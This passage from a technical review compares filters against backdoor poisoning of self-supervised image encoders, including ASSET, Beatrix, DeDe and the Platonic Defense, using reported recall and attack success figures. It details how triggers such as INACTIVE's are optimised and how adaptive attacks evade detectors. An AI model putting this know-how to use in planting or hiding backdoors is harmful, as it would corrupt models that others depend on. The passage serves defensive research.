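With four outputs, a flat response such as (1, 1, 1, 1) has a loss of 0, and a peaked one such as (4, 0, 0, 0) has a loss of 3. The defender trains the detector toward

min over θ of [ average of L over B − average of L over D ]

by alternating two steps. One step lowers the loss on a batch from B, and the next raises it on a batch from D.

A clean picture in D resembles the pictures in B, so the two steps push its loss in opposite directions and roughly cancel. No picture in B contains the trigger, so nothing offsets the step that raises the loss on poisons. After enough rounds, poisons should have a high loss and clean pictures a low one. This reasoning does not assume that the trigger is small, visible or the same in every picture.

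Pan and colleagues support the idea with Le Cam's classical bound. The lowest possible error in telling two distributions apart is ½(1 − TV), where TV is the total variation distance between them. If clean pictures never contain the trigger, TV is 1 and the error can be zero. This holds for almost any trigger, however faint. The bound shows that a perfect detector exists, but not that a defender can find it with 1,000 clean pictures.

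### A shortlist from the poisoned encoder

The two steps alone work poorly when poisons are rare. A batch of 200 pictures with a 1% poison rate contains about two poisons, so raising the average loss mostly raises it on clean pictures. The steps also work poorly against attacks that are learned slowly, such as CTRL. The detector needs long training to detect them, and by then it may have memorized which individual pictures belong to D, so that clean and poisoned pictures in D both have a high loss.

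ASSET therefore shortlists pictures from each batch of D and raises the loss only on those. An encoder trained on the suspect data first embeds the batch, along with a batch from B. A small network with one hidden layer of 128 units then learns to output 0 for pictures from B and 1 for pictures from D. Clean pictures occur in both batches, so the network's best output for them is about 0.5. Poisons occur only in D and should score close to 1. ASSET shortlists the pictures whose scores stand out from the rest of their batch. The shortlist can miss poisons, but it should contain few clean pictures.

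In a supervised test with a patch trigger at a 5% poison rate, the detector without the shortlist had 39.0% recall at a 37.3% false-positive rate. Adding the shortlist raised recall to 99.5%.

The shortlist makes the method partly dependent on the encoder again. If the encoder places poisons exactly among clean pictures, the small network cannot distinguish them. But the detector works from the pictures themselves, so it could still learn a trigger from a shortlist where poisons are only modestly overrepresented.

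After training, ASSET sets aside the half of the training set with the highest losses, which should contain all the poisons if the attacker poisoned no more than half. It fits a bell curve to the losses of the other half, then flags every picture whose loss has a density below 10⁻⁶ under that curve. Unlike spectral signatures and SPECTRE, ASSET does not require the defender to know the poison rate.

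### Results on CTRL

Pan and colleagues poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100 with CTRL's trigger, filtered each set and pretrained a new encoder on the rest. They used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a small vision transformer on ImageNet-100. They tried three contrastive methods and a masked autoencoder (MAE), which learns by reconstructing the hidden parts of an image.

| Dataset | Method | Recall | False-positive rate | ASR before | ASR after | ASR of clean encoder |
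|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SimCLR | 97.4% | 0.69% | 81.4% | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | MoCo v3 | 98.2% | 0.32% | 56.3% | 3.7% | 1.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | BYOL | 94.6% | 0.57% | 39.7% | 4.4% | 1.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | MAE | 97.2% | 0.73% | 15.9% | 3.4% | 1.6% |
| ImageNet-100 | SimCLR | 92.9% | 0.34% | 25.0% | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| ImageNet-100 | MoCo v3 | 91.4% | 0.10% | 23.6% | 2.1% | 0.3% |
| ImageNet-100 | BYOL | 97.4% | 0.21% | 40.9% | 1.4% | 0.4% |
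| ImageNet-100 | MAE | 98.8% | 0.17% | 30.7% | 1.7% | 0.3% |

In the first row, ASSET removed 487 of the 500 poisons and about 340 clean pictures, a precision of about 59%. Thirteen poisons remained among roughly 49,200 pictures. Accuracy on clean pictures rose from 85.3% before filtering to 85.9% after.

These experiments meet both tests of a filter set out at the start, which are recall on a training set with 1% poison and the ASR after retraining. They are the strongest evidence that a filter can stop a faint trigger. The density filter also caught most of CTRL's poisons on CIFAR-10 without any trusted images, but the lowest ASR after retraining was 13.3%.

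The ASSET paper gives the undefended ASR for SimCLR on CIFAR-10 as 81.4% in one table and 61.4% in another, although the result after filtering is the same in both. It also gives the false-positive rate in that setting as both 0.69% and 0.07%. Neither discrepancy changes the conclusion. A larger concern is that the results come from ASSET's designers, who drew the trusted pictures from the test set of the same dataset, which is the ideal case.

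They also varied the number of outputs, since a defender with unlabeled data may not know how many classes matter. With 5, 10, 100 and 1,000 outputs, recall on CTRL stayed between 92.6% and 97.4%. The false-positive rate was 2.8% with 1,000 outputs and below 0.4% with the other three.

### Older filters on the same pictures

Pan and colleagues ran five older filters on the same CIFAR-10 sets, using embeddings or training losses from SimCLR. One of the filters was spectral signatures, so these runs tested it on a self-supervised encoder. The "square" is the visible patch from Saha and colleagues.

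| Filter | Recall on CTRL | False-positive rate | ASR after | Recall on square | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 1.2% | 1.5% | 81.3% | 0.4% | 7.9% |
| SPECTRE | 0.4% | 1.5% | 81.4% | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Activation clustering | 36.8% | 21.3% | 36.5% | 9.9% | 28.4% |
| ABL | 20.2% | 1.3% | 46.6% | 6.2% | 7.6% |
| Beatrix | 73.4% | 2.8% | 16.8% | 2.8% | 7.8% |
| ASSET | 97.4% | 0.7% | 2.5% | 96.0% | 0.3% |

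Spectral signatures did no better than chance on CTRL. The percentages correspond to deleting 750 pictures from the whole set, 1.5 times the number of poisons. Only six of the deleted pictures were poisons, while random deletion would have removed seven or eight. The total suggests that the filter scored the entire training set as one group. The result therefore confirms that scoring everything as one group does not work, but it does not show whether scoring within clusters would.

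Beatrix normally needs clean examples of each class. Pan and colleagues instead gave it the 1,000 trusted pictures and processed all the classes together, and it still found 367 of CTRL's 500 poisons. A faint frequency trigger can therefore leave unusual combinations of features even when spectral scores are normal.

ABL's result is harder to explain. It removed only about 100 of the 500 poisons, yet the ASR fell from 81.4% to 46.6%. In Li and colleagues' experiments, removing a fifth of the poisons would have lowered the ASR much less. ABL may have caught the poisons that mattered most, or the ASR may vary widely between training runs. Either way, the number of remaining poisons alone gives only a rough estimate of the ASR.

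Most of the older filters did worse on the visible square than on CTRL, probably because the square's backdoor barely worked. It moved 435 test pictures, about one in ten, to the target class, compared with 79 for a clean encoder. ASSET found 96% of those poisons and reduced the number of pictures assigned to the target class to 87. Its detector learns to respond to the trigger, so a weak backdoor hurts it less than it hurts PatchSearch.

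The paper gives the square's poison rate as 0.5% in some places and 5% in others. On CIFAR-10 it must be 5%, because half of the target class is 2,500 pictures, or 5% of the training set, and the published percentages fit that count. The visible triggers were therefore five times as common as CTRL's.

### Optimized triggers

Sun and colleagues report that ASSET missed about 95% of BLTO's poisons on CIFAR-10. This is the most relevant evidence against ASSET, because BLTO does work by poisoning the training set. At 5% recall, ASSET would remove 25 of 500 poisons and lower the poison rate from 1% to about 0.95%.

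One possible explanation is that the shortlist holds mostly clean pictures. BLTO's generator is trained to keep triggered pictures close to the target class, so a network that takes only embeddings as input may be unable to separate poisoned trucks from clean ones. The detector would then learn little about the trigger from the shortlist.

ASSET's results on Narcissus complicate that explanation, because they show that an optimized trigger can defeat embedding filters without defeating ASSET. Pan and colleagues tested ASSET in supervised training with 25 poisons among 50,000 images. Six of the seven other detectors found none of the poisons, and Beatrix found 12%. ASSET found 92% and lowered the attack success rate from 99.7% to 9.7%.

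Several differences could explain the contrast. Narcissus could change each pixel value by up to 16 steps, twice BLTO's limit. The training methods also differ, and different researchers ran the filter. Running ASSET on CTRL and BLTO with the same code, encoder and trusted set would show whether BLTO is the cause.

Pan and colleagues also attacked ASSET, again only in supervised training. The attacker trains a copy of the detector, then adds noise to each poison to lower its loss. When the attacker knew the defender's networks and trusted pictures, recall fell to 60.6% on a patch trigger and 36.0% on Narcissus, but stayed at 98.1% on a blended image. The noise also damaged the triggers. It cut the ASR of Narcissus from 99.7% to 25.3% before filtering. Of the seven attacks adapted this way, only the patch attack kept an ASR above 50% after filtering.

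When the defender used a different network design from the attacker's copy, ASSET's recall was between 83.4% and 100%, but on one attack it also flagged 47.1% of the clean pictures. This test is closer to the poisoning threat considered here, because someone who uploads pictures to the web is unlikely to know the defender's network, though the attacker still had the trusted pictures.

### What a trusted set costs at web scale

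At five seconds each, a person could check the required thousand pictures in under an hour and a half, but it is harder to guarantee that they are clean and have enough coverage.

Suppose the defender takes 1,000 random pictures from a collection with 1% poison. About ten of them will be poisons. Pan and colleagues measured how contamination affects ASSET, using a patch trigger in supervised training:

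| Poisons among 1,000 trusted pictures | Recall |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.5% |
| 1 | 85.4% |
| 5 | 78.7% |
| 10 | 0.2% |

If the trusted set contains the trigger, the step that lowers the loss also acts on poisons. Using an unchecked random sample as the trusted set could therefore make the filter useless.

Checking by eye helps less with faint triggers. The raters in the study by Zhang and colleagues missed 31.2% of CTRL's poisons and rejected 27.2% of the clean pictures. At those rates, about three of the ten poisons would pass the check, along with about 720 clean pictures. The estimate is rough because half of the pictures in that study were poisons.

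A smaller trusted set is more likely to be free of poison. Ten random pictures from the same collection would all be clean about 90% of the time, and ASSET still had 98.2% recall on the CIFAR-10 patch with ten trusted pictures. But CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so ten pictures can include one from each. ASSET treats any content that appears in D but not in B as poison, because nothing offsets the step that raises the loss on it. Even a thousand pictures would leave out much of what a web collection contains.

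A mismatched trusted set can make ASSET fail completely. When Pan and colleagues filtered CIFAR-10 using trusted pictures from CIFAR-100, recall was 98.6% at a 0.8% false-positive rate. With STL-10, recall fell to 87.3% and the false-positive rate rose to 3.2%. With traffic signs, ASSET flagged every clean picture and none of the poisons. A defender who uses a curated dataset as the trusted set for a web collection would probably get results between these extremes.

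Covering more kinds of content takes more labor. Checking 100,000 pictures at five seconds each would take about 139 hours, which a large developer could pay for. Contamination may be less of a concern in very large collections, since 5,000 poisons among a billion pictures would almost never turn up in a random thousand. But that is one poison in 200,000, and Pan and colleagues tested no rate below one in 2,000.

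ASSET also needs more computation as the dataset grows. In supervised training on CIFAR-10, running ASSET and training the poisoned network it relies on each took about half an hour on one graphics card.

### DeDe and the Platonic Defense

DeDe, a detector from 2025, uses a decoder, a network meant to reconstruct a picture from its embedding. It compares the reconstruction with the input pixel by pixel and flags the input if the two differ too much. They should differ when a trigger makes the encoder embed a cat as a truck.

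DeDe has the same weakness as DEFUSE when used on a training set. A poisoned picture of a truck still shows a truck, so its embedding looks normal. The decoder loses some detail in every picture, so a faint pattern would add little to the reconstruction error, while a cluttered clean picture could have a large error. DeDe could in principle clean a training set if the poisons showed something other than the target class, but it did little better than chance on Noisy Alignment's composites, which partly fit that description.

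In *The Platonic Defense*, Chen and colleagues compare a suspect encoder with trusted ones. They rely on the observation that large encoders trained separately tend to agree on which pictures are similar. If the suspect encoder places a picture among trucks and trusted encoders such as DINOv2 or CLIP place it among cats, the disagreement suggests a backdoor.

They train a network that maps the embeddings from all the encoders into a common space and measures how well they agree:

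−E = α · (1/K) Σ cos(h_s, h_k) + β

Here h_s is the suspect encoder's embedding, h_k is trusted encoder k's embedding, and α and β are learned constants. A high energy E means the embeddings disagree. Training uses genuine examples, whose embeddings all come from one picture, and false examples, which combine the suspect encoder's embedding of one picture with the trusted encoders' embeddings of another. Neither requires a known trigger. A second network repairs suspicious embeddings. It learns to remove random noise from embeddings using the trusted ones as a guide, so it can move a truck-like embedding of a cat back toward cat embeddings.

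Chen and colleagues prove that, for an ideal energy function, the average gap between mismatched and genuine examples is at least the mutual information between the suspect and trusted embeddings. They also prove that the probability of accepting a mismatch is at most exp(−γ²/8κ²), where γ is the gap and κ measures how widely the energies vary. If we know only that the energies lie between a and b, κ² is (b − a)²/4. The gap cannot exceed b − a, so the bound never falls below exp(−1/2), or about 61%. The bound becomes useful only if the energies are clustered much more tightly than their full range implies.

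After repair, ASR averaged 3.4% over seven attacks, including BLTO. BLTO's own ASR was therefore at most about 24%, which it would reach only if the other six attacks had an ASR of zero.

DeDe's weakness on training sets applies here too, because the trusted encoders would also place a poisoned truck among trucks.

### How INACTIVE builds its trigger

In INACTIVE, the attacker starts with a clean pretrained encoder, optimizes it together with the trigger, and delivers the finished encoder instead of poisoned images. Zhang and colleagues follow the setup of BadEncoder, an earlier attack whose trigger is a visible patch.

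They first tried replacing the patch with faint triggers from other attacks. Over six pairs of pretraining and downstream datasets, the average ASR was 10.9% for WaNet, which slightly warps the picture, and 29.3% for CTRL's trigger. CTRL's trigger did succeed on one pair, reaching an ASR of 98.0% on traffic signs with an encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10.

Zhang and colleagues blame the similarity between these triggers and ordinary augmentations. Contrastive training teaches an encoder to ignore random changes in color and brightness, so it may also ignore a trigger that resembles them. As evidence, they trained a classifier to distinguish WaNet's triggered pictures from augmented ones by their features, and it had difficulty doing so. They also prove that a trigger cannot work if it is one of the augmentations and the encoder gives all augmented versions of a picture the same embedding. This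 follows directly from those two conditions, since the triggered picture must then have the same embedding as the original. The practical claim that an encoder also ignores changes merely similar to its augmentations rests on the experiments.

The trigger generator therefore has three objectives:

L = L_stealthy + 0.1 · L_disentangle + 5 · L_alignment

- L_stealthy keeps the triggered picture close to the original. It combines PSNR, SSIM, a learned measure of visual difference and a distance between the distributions of clean and triggered features.
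- L_disentangle falls as the triggered picture moves away from augmented versions of the original in hue, saturation and brightness.
- L_alignment falls as the embeddings of triggered pictures approach that of a reference picture from the target class.

The attacker alternates between updating the generator and the encoder. The encoder's objective also uses L_alignment, plus terms that keep its embeddings of clean images close to those of the original encoder.

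The average ASR over the six dataset pairs was 99.1%. For an encoder pretrained on STL-10 and used on CIFAR-10, removing L_disentangle from the generator's objective lowered the ASR from 99.6% to 67.8%, and removing L_alignment lowered it to 10.2%. Removing L_stealthy lowered the PSNR from 41.8 dB to 5.7 dB, a distortion anyone would notice.

### INACTIVE against Beatrix and other detectors

Zhang and colleagues gave Beatrix 500 clean and 500 triggered pictures for each of two encoders:

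| Encoder pretrained on | Attack | Triggered pictures caught | Clean pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BadEncoder | 499 of 500 | 24 of 500 |
| CIFAR-10 | INACTIVE | 0 of 500 | 24 of 500 |
| STL-10 | BadEncoder | 458 of 500 | 24 of 500 |
| STL-10 | INACTIVE | 5 of 500 | 24 of 500 |

Beatrix's recall on INACTIVE was lower than its false-positive rate, so it flagged a smaller share of triggered pictures than of clean ones. Beatrix failed completely in this test, but the attacker had built the encoder and half of the pictures carried the trigger. On a training set that had actually been poisoned, Beatrix found 73.4% of CTRL's poisons.

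INACTIVE moves the features of triggered pictures away from those of clean pictures in general and toward the target. During the attack, the measured divergence between clean and triggered features rose from 12.8 to 19.0, while the divergence between triggered and reference features fell from 0.50 to 0.002. Beatrix may pass the triggered pictures because they look like ordinary members of the target class, but a filter that searches for dense groups might still detect them.

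Most of the other tests involve defenses that inspect a model or its inputs, and DECREE, Neural Cleanse and STRIP all failed. The Grad-CAM result is more relevant to filters. Heatmaps of clean and triggered pictures looked alike, which supports the expectation that PatchSearch would struggle to locate a trigger spread over the whole picture.

### ASSET on a set made entirely of poison

To test ASSET, Zhang and colleagues added INACTIVE's trigger to every picture in the CIFAR-10 training set and trained a ResNet-18 feature extractor on the poisoned set. They report a recall of 7.14% at a false-positive rate of 1.8% and conclude that the poisons largely evade ASSET. Because the training set contained no clean pictures, the false-positive rate must have been measured on other pictures, which they do not identify.

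ASSET's cutoff relies on at least half of the training set being clean. When every picture is a poison, ASSET fits its curve to the poisons with the lower losses and flags only pictures that look unusual compared with them.

This can limit recall to about 1%, even if the detector gives every poison a far higher loss than any clean picture. Suppose the poisons' losses follow a bell curve. The lower half has an average 0.80 standard deviations below the center and a standard deviation 0.60 times the original. If the fitted standard deviation is 1, the density drops below 10⁻⁶ at about 5.1 fitted standard deviations above the fitted average, which is about 2.3 original standard deviations above the center. Only about 1.2% of the poisons lie beyond that point. The reported 7.14% is therefore not evidence that the trigger is hard to detect.

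The shortlist fails for a similar reason. It selects pictures that stand out from their batch, but when the whole batch is poisoned, the trigger doesn't make any picture stand out. The feature extractor is also unsuitable, because training on pictures that all carry the trigger gives a network no basis for linking the trigger to one class.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that ASSET relies mainly on the visible characteristics of triggers. But ASSET found between 91.4% and 98.8% of CTRL's faint poisons, which contradicts this.

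The experiment therefore gives no estimate of ASSET's recall on a set with 1% poison. A relevant test would add INACTIVE's trigger to 500 truck images, pretrain an ordinary encoder on the whole set, run ASSET, and retrain on the remaining images. There might be no backdoor to remove, because INACTIVE's attacker normally adjusts the encoder to respond to the trigger, which a data poisoner cannot do.
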